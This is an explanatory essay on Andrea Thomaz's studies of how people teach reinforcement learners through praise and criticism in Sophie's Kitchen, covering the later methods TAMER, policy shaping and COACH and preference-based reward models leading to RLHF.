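# Andrea Thomaz's interactive reinforcement learning and its relation to learning from human feedback

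## What people did when Thomaz gave them a reward signal

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches a program act and praises or criticizes it as it goes, and the program changes its behavior to earn more praise. The method is attractive because people can often recognize good behavior that they could not program. But praise is ambiguous. Someone who says "good" may be judging what the program just did, cheering it on, or nudging it toward the next step, and the program needs some rule for turning the word into a number. The same difficulty now affects language models, whose developers train them partly on people's judgments of their answers.

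The roboticist Andrea Thomaz wrote her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), on how untrained people teach a machine. Her supervisor at the MIT Media Lab was the robot designer Cynthia Breazeal. Thomaz later supervised robotics theses at the Georgia Institute of Technology and led a laboratory in Texas. The laboratory's publication list, UT Austin's *Books & Book Chapters*, includes work on learning from inaccurate human feedback as late as 2020.

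### Reward, value and Q-learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. The reward is just a number that the designers set the program to maximize. The program is called the agent, its current situation is the state, and its rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy.

The reward for an action may come much later, so the agent has to weigh future rewards against present ones. A discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. With Thomaz's discount factor of 0.75, a reward of 1 counts as 0.75 if it comes one step later and about 0.56 if it comes two steps later.

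Thomaz chose a standard RL method, Q-learning, so that her findings would carry over to other methods. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one entry for every pairing of a state and an action. The entry, called the action value or Q-value, is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted reward it will get after taking that action in that state. After each action the agent corrects one entry:

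Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimated value of any action in the new state, and γ is the discount factor. The reward plus the discounted future value gives a new estimate, and each update moves the old estimate part of the way toward it. The learning rate α sets how far, and Thomaz set it at 0.3, or 30% of the way.

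The formula does not depend on where r comes from, so a person can supply it. In 2001, Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent that learned from its users' rewards. A year later, Kaplan and colleagues trained a robot by adapting clicker training, in which an animal trainer marks a success with a click. Makers of computer games had also let players reward and punish virtual pets. Most of these systems treated the person's reward as if it came from the environment. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), and believed they were the first to do so directly.

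### Sophie's Kitchen

They used a computer game in which Sophie, a simulated robot, stands in a kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven. She can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. To bake a cake, she must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which bring a reward of −1 and return the game to its starting state.

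The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Thomaz gives one solution that takes 28 actions. With a discount factor of 0.75, the reward for the finished cake is worth less than one two-thousandth of its full value at the first action. Sophie could wander for a very long time before that reward affected her early choices, so rewards from a person along the way can make a big difference.

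Players gave rewards with the mouse. Dragging up produced a green bar and a positive reward, and dragging down produced a red bar and a negative one. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and players could give them at any time. They could also click on an object before dragging, which the instructions said would tell Sophie what the message was about: "As in, 'Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about...'" But the algorithm did not use the object and applied every reward to Sophie's last action. The researchers recorded the object to find out what players were trying to say.

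One click is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose Sophie has turned from the shelf to the table and then left again, back to the shelf, with her hands empty and every value in her table still at zero. The player notices the empty bowl in front of her and clicks +1 on it, meaning "pick this up next." The update is

0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

and it goes to turning left at the table. Picking up the bowl, which is all the player had in mind, stays at zero. (Thomaz also built in a reward of −0.04 for every state short of the goal. Adding it would lower the figure to 0.288 and change nothing else.)

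The mistake then spreads to an earlier action. The next time Sophie turns from the shelf to the table and no one clicks, the value of that turn rises by 0.3 × (0 + 0.75 × 0.3), or 0.0675, because it leads to a place where turning left looks valuable. Sophie now assigns a slightly higher value to going back and forth between the table and shelf than to touching the bowl.

### What the first 18 players did

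Thomaz and colleagues recruited 18 people from the MIT campus community by email and paid them partly according to how well Sophie baked in a final test. Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked. All but one succeeded, so people can teach a Q-learner this way. But the game logs and interviews afterward suggested that the players were not sending the signal the algorithm assumed.

Many players used reward as guidance about what the agent, Sophie, should do next, although the algorithm was designed for feedback on what she had already done. If players had meant their object rewards as feedback, they should have clicked on the object Sophie had just used, but for eight players, fewer than half of these clicks did so. The researchers also counted positive rewards given to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. They argued that these rewards could only be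 guidance, since Sophie had not yet done anything with the object that deserved a reward. Fifteen of the 18 players gave at least one.

That figure is less certain than it looks. Players were told not to give Sophie instructions but were given a way to point at objects, and people with no other way to give directions will probably use it for that. Some players told the interviewers that they never understood what object rewards meant, so some of the clicks may have been experiments with the interface. The test case is also more ambiguous than the researchers claimed. In Thomaz's own 28-action solution, the tray stays on the shelf, empty, until the batter is ready, so a player who rewards the tray just as Sophie turns back to fetch it may well be approving of the turn. Still, other players said in the interviews that they had clicked on the object they wanted Sophie to use next, and their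 account fits the logs. It seems safe to conclude that people guided Sophie, but we don't know how many of them would have done so with a plain plus-and-minus button.

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Players favored positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, which undercut the researchers' initial explanation that players were rewarding her improvement. This tendency to give more praise than criticism even while the agent performs poorly is called the positive bias.

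Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie as a social being who needed encouragement, and several said in the interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Players may also have stopped criticizing her because they thought she was ignoring the criticism. A Q-learning agent responds to criticism by lowering a number in a table, but it shows no immediate reaction that a player could see.

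The two explanations call for different remedies, and the group tried both. For the first, they planned a separate channel for general encouragement ("Doing good Sophie!"), so that people could again use the ordinary reward to judge actions. Thomaz and Breazeal described the result in a 2008 journal paper, *Teachable Robots*. According to MacQuarrie (2012), who summarized the paper for an online cognitive science collection, players who could direct a reward at the robot itself gave more even amounts of positive and negative reward. The encouragement explanation predicts this result, but MacQuarrie gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much of the bias was encouragement.

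The ratio of rewards to actions averaged 0.77 and rose over the first three quarters of training, until many players were rewarding nearly every move. The researchers had expected people to tire of giving rewards, as earlier work with Cobot suggested. Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise to players seeing that their rewards were working. Players described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden improvements after a restart, which is how a Q-learner looks to an observer. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is anecdotal. Another possible explanation is that Sophie did more things worth praising later in training.

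Players' use of object clicks is better evidence that people adapt to the learner. Many players tried the clicks early and then stopped, telling the interviewers that they "did not seem to be working." They were right, and they had worked it out from Sophie's behavior alone. The meaning of a person's reward signal can therefore change during training. The same player may mean one thing by a click in the first five minutes and something else, or nothing, by the end.

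### Changing the learner to fit the teacher

*Sophie's Kitchen*, the group's project page at the MIT Media Lab, attributes the faster learning in the later studies to agents that take advantage of how people tend to teach. Some of those studies support this explanation more strongly than others.

The first redesign gave guidance its own mouse button. Right-clicking an object drew a yellow square around it. Sophie now paused for 1.5 seconds before each action, and if the player had marked an object, she chose at random among the actions involving it. In the earlier example, right-clicking the bowl would lead her to pick it up, and she would get no reward for turning left.

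Thomaz compared 11 players who had this button with 17 who had only feedback. With the button, Sophie needed an average of 368 actions to learn the task, compared with 816 without it, and averaged 11.8 failed attempts instead of 18.9. She also visited about half as many different states.

These effects are large, but the comparison was not randomized. Thomaz recruited the guidance players later and gave them different instructions. They could also send more information, and almost any learner does better when told which object matters. So the result does not show how much the misread rewards had hurt learning. In a smaller test, Thomaz trained 20 Sophies herself on a simplified task. She gave them all the same strict feedback but gave guidance to only half. Those with guidance needed 39% fewer actions. Thomaz did not confuse guidance with feedback in either condition, so the extra information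 alone can produce a gain of about that size. The players' 55% improvement may also include some benefit from cleaner rewards, but the tasks differed, so subtracting one figure from the other would not measure that benefit.

The undo redesign is more informative because players sent the same signal as before and only its interpretation changed. Thomaz reasoned that people use praise to mean that an action was good, but use criticism to mean both that the action was bad and that the agent should now do something about it. After the change, a reward below −0.25 still lowered the action's value, but it also made Sophie reverse the action if she could, by putting down what she had picked up or turning back the way she had come.

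Thomaz tested this on the web by randomly assigning 97 players to conditions. Failures during training fell from 6.94 to 4.37 on average, and Sophie reached her first success in 165 actions instead of 209. The total number of actions also fell, from 256 to 224, but that difference was not statistically significant. The web task was much easier than the full kitchen, with no bowl or spoon, and took people 5 to 15 minutes, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. Still, the improvement is good evidence that a learner can learn more from the same criticism by interpreting it differently. MacQuarrie adds that undo helped players feel that Sophie was not ignoring their criticism. Thomaz measured how well Sophie learned with undo but did not report the balance of praise and blame, so her results don't show whether it also made players criticize more.

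The meaning of criticism varied even within the thesis. Thomaz also worked with Leonardo, a furry humanoid robot that learned tasks in conversation. When a teacher told Leonardo "not quite" after a demonstration, it didn't undo anything, but waited for the teacher to lead it through the missing steps. The other robot took criticism as a request to go back. Both interpretations made sense in their settings.

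A third change went the other way and gave the teacher more information about the learner. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at each object involved in the actions she currently rated about equally, so that a lot of looking around meant a lot of uncertainty. Thomaz compared web players who saw this with others who had guidance but no gaze. The share of guidance that arrived when Sophie had three or more options rose from 36% to 48%, and the share that arrived when she had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (The two categories overlap at three, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

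Thomaz concludes that players matched their help to Sophie's needs, but they may have just had more time to click. Sophie's gaze took longest when she was most uncertain, which gave players longer to respond at those moments whether or not they understood what the looking meant. The statistical evidence is also weak. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. On the stricter two-tailed test, the rise from 36% to 48% would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance.

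### A second laboratory rebuilds the kitchen

All these players came from the MIT campus or volunteered online, and the first 18 rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which is high for ordinary users. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) tested the kitchen with a less expert group of 40 students and local residents, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant trained Sophie three times on each of two systems, and half the group started with each system.

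One system followed Thomaz and Breazeal's design, with rewards, guidance, gaze and undo. The other, SPARC, which Senft and colleagues had developed, gave the teacher control over Sophie's actions. Sophie indicated the action she was about to take, and the teacher had two seconds to replace it with another. The teacher didn't have to give explicit rewards, because the program assigned them automatically. An action the teacher had chosen got a reward of 0.5, and one the teacher let pass got 0.25, since doing nothing counted as approval.

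Only 12.5% of the participants managed to train Sophie with feedback and guidance, whereas 17 of 18 succeeded with feedback alone in the original study. With SPARC, people did better, took less time, ran into fewer disasters and reported a lower workload. Senft and colleagues attributed the failures largely to people not rewarding correct actions consistently.

This result would count seriously against Thomaz's design if it came from the same Sophie, but the original source code was unavailable, so Senft and colleagues rebuilt the agent. Their version always took the action with the highest value, while Thomaz's left some room for chance. More important, the rebuilt learner did not pass value back from one state to the one before. In ordinary Q-learning, as in the 0.0675 above, an action can gain value from what it leads to, so a player can miss a few steps. In the rebuilt version, the player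 had to reward each step of a long recipe, because an unrewarded step gained no value from the steps after it. Senft and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that whatever Sophie learned would come from the teacher, and they note that full Q-learning would have performed better. SPARC used the same limited learner but suffered much less because it rewarded every step automatically. The 12.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how Thomaz's own agent would have done with beginners, though it does suggest that explicit rewards can easily fail when beginners give them.

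The participants' comments on the two systems are more useful for judging her findings. Thirty-eight of the 40 preferred SPARC, and half of the group explained their choice in terms of control, using words such as "command" or "what I want" that the question had not suggested. Ten found the feedback system more natural and closer to how people really learn, but most of those ten must still have preferred SPARC. Thomaz had inferred from clicks on an empty bowl that people wanted to direct the learner. These participants, who had a different background and used a different interface, expressed that wish in words.

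## Three answers to what praise and criticism mean: TAMER, policy shaping and COACH

Thomaz kept Q-learning and redesigned the interaction around it. Other researchers, and later Thomaz herself, changed how the algorithm interprets praise and criticism.

There is a good case for treating praise and criticism as ordinary reward, as the first version of Sophie did. Standard RL algorithms then work without changes, and a teacher can in principle reward only the result and let the agent learn how to reach it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites two successes with this approach, the control of a prosthetic arm and the chat-room agent Cobot.

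### How praise can make an agent go in circles

The main problem is that an RL agent adds up reward over time, so a steady supply of small praise can be worth more than finishing the task. Suppose Sophie could finish the cake with her next action and earn a reward of 1, after which the game would end. Or she could pick up a spoon, for which an encouraging player gives her 0.5, put it down for nothing, and repeat this forever. Each round takes two steps. With Thomaz's discount factor of 0.75, the praise from each round therefore counts 0.75² times as much as the praise from the round before. The loop is worth

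0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75² + 0.5 × 0.75⁴ + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 1.14

That is more than the cake is worth, so an agent that maximizes reward will never bake it. This is a positive reward cycle. The numbers are only an illustration, and a real player would probably stop praising the spoon at some point. The result depends heavily on the discount factor. Below about 0.71 the cake would be worth more, while at 0.99 the loop would be worth about 25.

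In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) connected these cycles to the positive bias Thomaz had observed. They recruited people online to train a simulated robot to walk to a goal on a small grid, using discount factors from 0 to 1. The more weight the robot gave to future reward, the less often it reached the goal. The program also built a model of each person's rewards. In 35 of the 42 models, at least one loop earned more praise than criticism, so a robot that gave future reward full weight would have circled forever. Even among people who gave more criticism than praise, half had models with such a loop.

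Earlier researchers seem to have worked around the problem without identifying it. Programmers who write reward functions rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found that Cobot used 0.7 and Thomaz used 0.75. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central theoretical contribution of this line of research as the recognition that human feedback is not ordinary reward.

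### TAMER: praise as a judgment of a recent action

Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) had already introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that ignores future reward altogether. They reasoned that people consider an action's consequences before they judge it. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) give the example of a checkers teacher who criticizes a move that loses no pieces now but will lead to trouble later. If the feedback already takes the future into account, the agent does not need to add up future feedback.

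TAMER learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the feedback a person would give for action a in state s. When feedback arrives, the program compares it with the prediction and adjusts H to reduce the error. When the person gives no feedback, it leaves H unchanged, since the person may have stopped paying attention. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

In the spoon example, H would predict 1 for finishing the cake and 0.5 for picking up the spoon, so the agent would finish the cake. The agent could still loop if the person's feedback favored the looping action at every step, but then it would be doing what the person had taught it.

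People also need time to react. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action separately. The program therefore assumed that feedback referred to actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier and spread the credit evenly over that period. An action that fell entirely within the period got 37.5% of the credit.

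Tetris was slow enough for people to judge each move. Nine people trained agents to play it, using one key for praise and another for criticism. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. This was much faster learning than with the published methods in Knox and Stone's comparison table, none of which had cleared more than five lines by that point. But human feedback didn't produce expert play. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better, while the best published method reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

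An agent that ignores the future also can't work backward from a reward at the goal, so the teacher has to judge the route. Knox and Stone's later experiments suggest another way to avoid cycles. In a second version of the grid task, reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start and its rewards kept counting, so finishing no longer cut off the praise. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 now did about as well as those that ignored the future, and they had learned more about the goal. When Knox and Stone blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with that discount factor found another way, but none with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

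That robot could update its plans for all 30 squares many times between steps. Knox and Stone also tested one that planned mostly around its current position, as an agent in a larger world would have to, and it did much worse. They suspect positive bias was again the cause, because praise made the squares the robot already knew look better than the unexplored ones near the goal.

The original TAMER has no way to take guidance. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, added guidance for a humanoid robot named Nexi. While carrying out one action, the robot announced the next, and the teacher could praise or criticize that plan with two extra buttons. H learned from this feedback just as it did from feedback on completed actions. A teacher could therefore discourage a dangerous action before the robot took it.

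The paper describes a prototype and does not compare it with ordinary TAMER. The extra buttons also give a teacher less control than Sophie's guidance button did, because the teacher can reject a planned turn but can't tell the robot to pick up the bowl instead.

### Policy shaping: praise as fallible evidence

People sometimes press the wrong button or misjudge an action. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, a paper that Thomaz co-wrote, treated each signal as evidence that an action was right or wrong, and allowed for the evidence to be mistaken. Let C be the chance that a signal is correct, and let d be the number of times the teacher has praised an action in a given state minus the number of times the teacher has criticized it. The probability that the action is right is then

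C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

Suppose C is 0.7 and the teacher has praised an action three times and criticized it once. Then d is 2, and the probability is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. If C were 0.5, the teacher's signals would be no better than coin flips, and the probability would stay at 0.5 however many there were. When C is above 0.5, more praise raises the probability, but never above 1, so praise doesn't accumulate as it does in a positive reward cycle.

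The agent also learns from a reward built into the task, such as points in a game. It combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose its own experience favors another action by 0.6 to 0.4, and the teacher has not commented on that other action. The praised action then scores 0.4 × 0.84, or about 0.34, against 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, and the agent will choose it about 53% of the time. (Griffith and colleagues used a slightly stricter formula, which assumes that only one action is right in each state.)

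They tested the method with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. In six of eight conditions, policy shaping did better than three methods that first turned feedback into a reward. The comparison favored it somewhat, because it was given the true value of C, while the researchers had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback. When the researchers added the teacher's feedback to the game's reward, the Frogger agent could get stuck in endless loops, and Pac-Man went back and forth between neighboring squares until a ghost came near.

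A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that subtracting criticism from praise turns feedback into a value after all. Arithmetically it does, but the agent doesn't add this value up over future steps, so the value doesn't make a loop attractive.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), which Thomaz also co-authored, tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set C at 0.7 and gave the feedback to agents that then played 1,000 games. On one board, the agents averaged 462 points with human feedback, 444 with simulated feedback and 426 with none. On the other, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated feedback was based on a single winning strategy and marked good alternatives as wrong, while people could recognize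 several ways to win.

The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, so the program needed a rule for silence too. Agents learned best when the program counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told the volunteers that it would count against Pac-Man. Counting silence as approval would probably have helped whatever the volunteers meant by it, because the recordings showed better-than-random play and the agents learned more from a data set that marked every action good than from one that marked every action bad. The result may therefore not mean that people tend to be silent when they approve.

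In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later used neural networks to extend the method to larger problems, which they tested in simulation. In all of these versions, praise keeps the same meaning as the agent improves. The Pac-Man test couldn't have shown whether that meaning should change, because the volunteers were judging recordings and their feedback didn't affect how Pac-Man played.

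### COACH: praise as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's judgment of an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Some participants had a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, others had an "alright" dog that took a safe detour, and others had a "good" dog that took the shortest safe route. After two rounds, every dog took the detour.

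Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. For the first step of the detour, the average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The ratings after bad behavior differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The feedback was therefore policy-dependent, meaning that the same step could earn praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before.

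MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback measures advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The detour's advantage is then 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, 0 for one that always takes the detour, and −4 for one that always takes the shortest safe route.

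The ratings after bad and good behavior fit this pattern, but the −18.3 after alright behavior does not. Perhaps participants were annoyed that the dog had not improved after two rounds of feedback, which had no effect because MacGlashan and colleagues had scripted its behavior. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's earlier behavior, but weaker evidence that advantage correctly describes that dependence.

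Knox, Fasel and Stone had already guessed in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and they recommended learning methods that can adapt to a changing target. TAMER therefore keeps revising its predictions. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), instead treats the change in standards as part of what feedback means.

Actor-critic algorithms are an existing family of RL methods that estimate an action's advantage and adjust the policy accordingly. COACH uses the person's feedback in place of the estimate:

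change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. The feedback is f, the learning rate is α, and π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. ∇π(s, a) gives the direction in which to adjust θ to make that action more likely. Praise moves θ in this direction, criticism moves it in the opposite direction, and without feedback it stays the same. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that common actions get more updates. If people's feedback matches advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

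Advantage also explains why praise might fade. If the dog takes the shortest route half the time and crosses the green squares the other half, V(s) is 5 and the shortest route has an advantage of 5. Once the dog takes the shortest route 90% of the time, V(s) is 9 and the advantage is only 1. A teacher can gradually stop praising the dog without losing the behavior, because COACH doesn't change the policy when it receives no feedback.

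TAMER has more trouble with fading praise. If H predicts 5 for an action and the teacher gives 1, the prediction falls, even though the teacher approved. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case like this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after the trainer rewarded it once.

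They also compared COACH and TAMER on five behaviors. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from separately taught parts. The comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary people would do, because the trainer was a co-author of the paper who deliberately used the fading praise that COACH can handle. COACH also had a stronger reward that applied to a long history of actions, while TAMER assigned credit only to actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. Some of TAMER's failures may therefore have come from this short time window and not from how it interpreted praise.

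### How well the methods fit Sophie's players

In their basic forms, all three methods would treat the player's click on the empty bowl, which was meant to tell Sophie to pick it up, as praise for the turn she had just made. TAMER would predict more praise for that turn, policy shaping with C at 0.7 would raise the probability that it was right from 0.5 to 0.7, and COACH would make Sophie more likely to repeat it. But unlike Q-learning, TAMER and policy shaping would not pass the mistake back to earlier actions through future values. Only the 2012 extension of TAMER allows for guidance, and only about actions the robot has already planned.

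The methods deal better with positive bias, since none of them adds up future praise. But too much praise can still cause errors. If TAMER's predictions start at zero, praise for a poor action ranks it above better actions the agent hasn't tried, and the agent may repeat it until someone criticizes it. Knox and Stone report that eight Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their agents couldn't clear 10 lines a game. Policy shaping uses the same C for praise and criticism, so it will give too much weight to praise from someone who often encourages wrong actions but rarely criticizes right ones.

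In theory, COACH has an advantage here. If a teacher adds the same amount of praise to every action in a given state, the effects cancel out on average, but not if the teacher encourages some actions more than others. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examined how the bias relates to a robot's appearance.

Of the three, only COACH interprets praise differently as the learner improves. If praise reflects advantage, it should fade with that improvement, yet Sophie's players rewarded her increasingly often over most of training. She may not have learned the task well enough for the fading to begin. None of the three methods tracks what the teacher believes about the learner, which a program would need to do to understand why players gave up on object clicks.

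They also leave out Thomaz's undo response. Criticism makes the agent less likely to repeat an action but never makes it reverse one.

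## Learning a reward from human comparisons: Christiano et al. and language models

TAMER, policy shaping and COACH depend on a person who judges the agent's actions one by one. That is practical for a small robot, but an agent learning an Atari game from the screen may need thousands of hours of play, more than anyone will watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind instead occasionally showed a person two short clips of the agent's behavior and asked which was better. They treated each choice as evidence of a hidden reward function, a measure of what the person wants that the person may be unable to write down. A program can estimate this function from the choices, and the agent can then train on the estimate with no one watching.

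Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the fullest case for this approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They argued that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still recognize one. If a person teaches the agent only what to achieve, the agent can find out how, and may become better at the task than its teacher. They thought the kind of feedback used in TAMER and COACH limits the agent's performance more, because people need to know roughly which actions are best before they can judge them.

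Knox and Stone had already pointed out that people can judge tasks they could not demonstrate. Leike and colleagues differ from them on who should work out which actions led to a good result. Knox and Stone wanted an attentive trainer to do it, since this spares the agent a hard problem. Leike and colleagues wanted to leave it to the agent, so that the person only has to recognize a good result, such as a good cake.

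### How the reward model learns from choices

Three processes run at the same time in Christiano and colleagues' system:

- The agent acts, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
- A person compares pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and answers "left," "right," "tie" or "can't tell."
- The program fits a reward model, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step, to the person's choices. The agent then continues with the updated predictions.

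To fit the model, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps in clip A, R_B is the same sum for clip B, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the model gives a total of 2 to a clip of Sophie stirring the batter and 1 to a clip of her picking up the spoon and putting it down. The predicted chance that a person prefers the stirring is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Any two totals that differ by 1 would give the same figure.

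People also make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. This lowers the prediction from 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%. The prediction can never rise above 95%, so one mistaken click has less influence on the model.

The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is about 0.35 if the person chooses the stirring and 1.23 if the person chooses the spoon. The program adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the comparisons. It counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards the "can't tell" answers. The person doesn't mark which moment made a clip better, so the program has to infer that from many comparisons.

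### Why equal generosity cancels out

Thomaz's players gave more praise than criticism even while Sophie was doing badly. Comparing two clips removes this bias if the bias affects both equally. Suppose a generous rater overvalues each of the two kitchen clips by 3. The totals become 5 and 4, but the difference is still 1, so the predicted preference is still 73%. More generally, if both clips are k steps long, adding a constant c to the reward at every step multiplies every term in the formula by exp(kc), which cancels.

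This works only if the clips are the same length. If c were 0.5 and one clip had two more steps, that clip would gain 1 more than the other. Christiano and colleagues used clips of equal length, 25 steps each in the Atari games.

A rater's rising standards can cancel out in the same way. A rater who has become harder to please may think less of both clips and still prefer the same one, so comparisons remove some of the policy-dependence that COACH is designed to interpret. Some may remain, because the two clips usually start from different situations and a rater may expect more in one than in the other.

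Encouragement doesn't cancel when the rater gives it to only one clip. If the rater adds 3 to the spoon clip because Sophie seems to be struggling, the totals become 2 and 4, and the predicted chance that the rater prefers the stirring falls from 73% to 12%.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the fit, so the program also can't learn from the choices whether an uneventful step is worth +0.5 or −0.5. This matters when the agent's actions can end the task, because a small positive reward at every step can make stalling worth more than finishing, as in a positive reward cycle. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. They also hid the ends of games from the agent and removed early endings from the robot tasks, so that endings would not reveal what the task was.

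In a task with no end, a constant adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't favor stalling. Knox and Stone had found that a similar change let their grid robots learn with a discount factor of 0.99. This may partly explain why Christiano and colleagues could use discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995 with human judgments, while Thomaz used 0.75.

### What the comparisons achieved

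On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, training with 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually somewhat less useful than those from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. They were more useful on the task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

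The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of them, but often less than agents trained on the game's score. The agent never got past the first level of the block-hopping game Qbert, and the researchers suspected that short clips of it were confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons beat an agent trained on the score with the same RL algorithm. Random exploration seldom led the score-trained agent to pass a car, while raters tended to favor any progress toward passing one. Each result from human comparisons came from a single run, so the differences between games are uncertain.

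The saving in human time is more convincing. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their work. The researchers also taught the hopping robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues concluded from a test on Pong, a table tennis game, that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behavior changes during training. When the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on endlessly. A program with access to the true reward had made the comparisons, so human error can't explain this. The reward model had been trained only on early play and had learned only part of what mattered.

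Christiano et al. chose comparisons over scores because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they give no figures for this. They tested both formats, but a program supplied the answers, so the test measured how well the reward model learned, not how consistent people were. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither format was consistently better on Atari.

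The raters' instructions may also have made them more consistent. For the hopping robot, raters were instructed to favor movement to the right and use height only to break ties. Rules like these would probably make scores more consistent too. They also mean that the hidden reward the raters applied was partly the researchers' own.

### From video clips to language models

Good writing is also easier to recognize than to define, and researchers soon applied the method to language models. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces this step to a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Stiennon and colleagues used the method for summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow instructions. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT,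 apart from slight differences in data collection.

The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the InstructGPT version, developers first train a model on about 10,000 examples of good answers. Next, people compare different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, the language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

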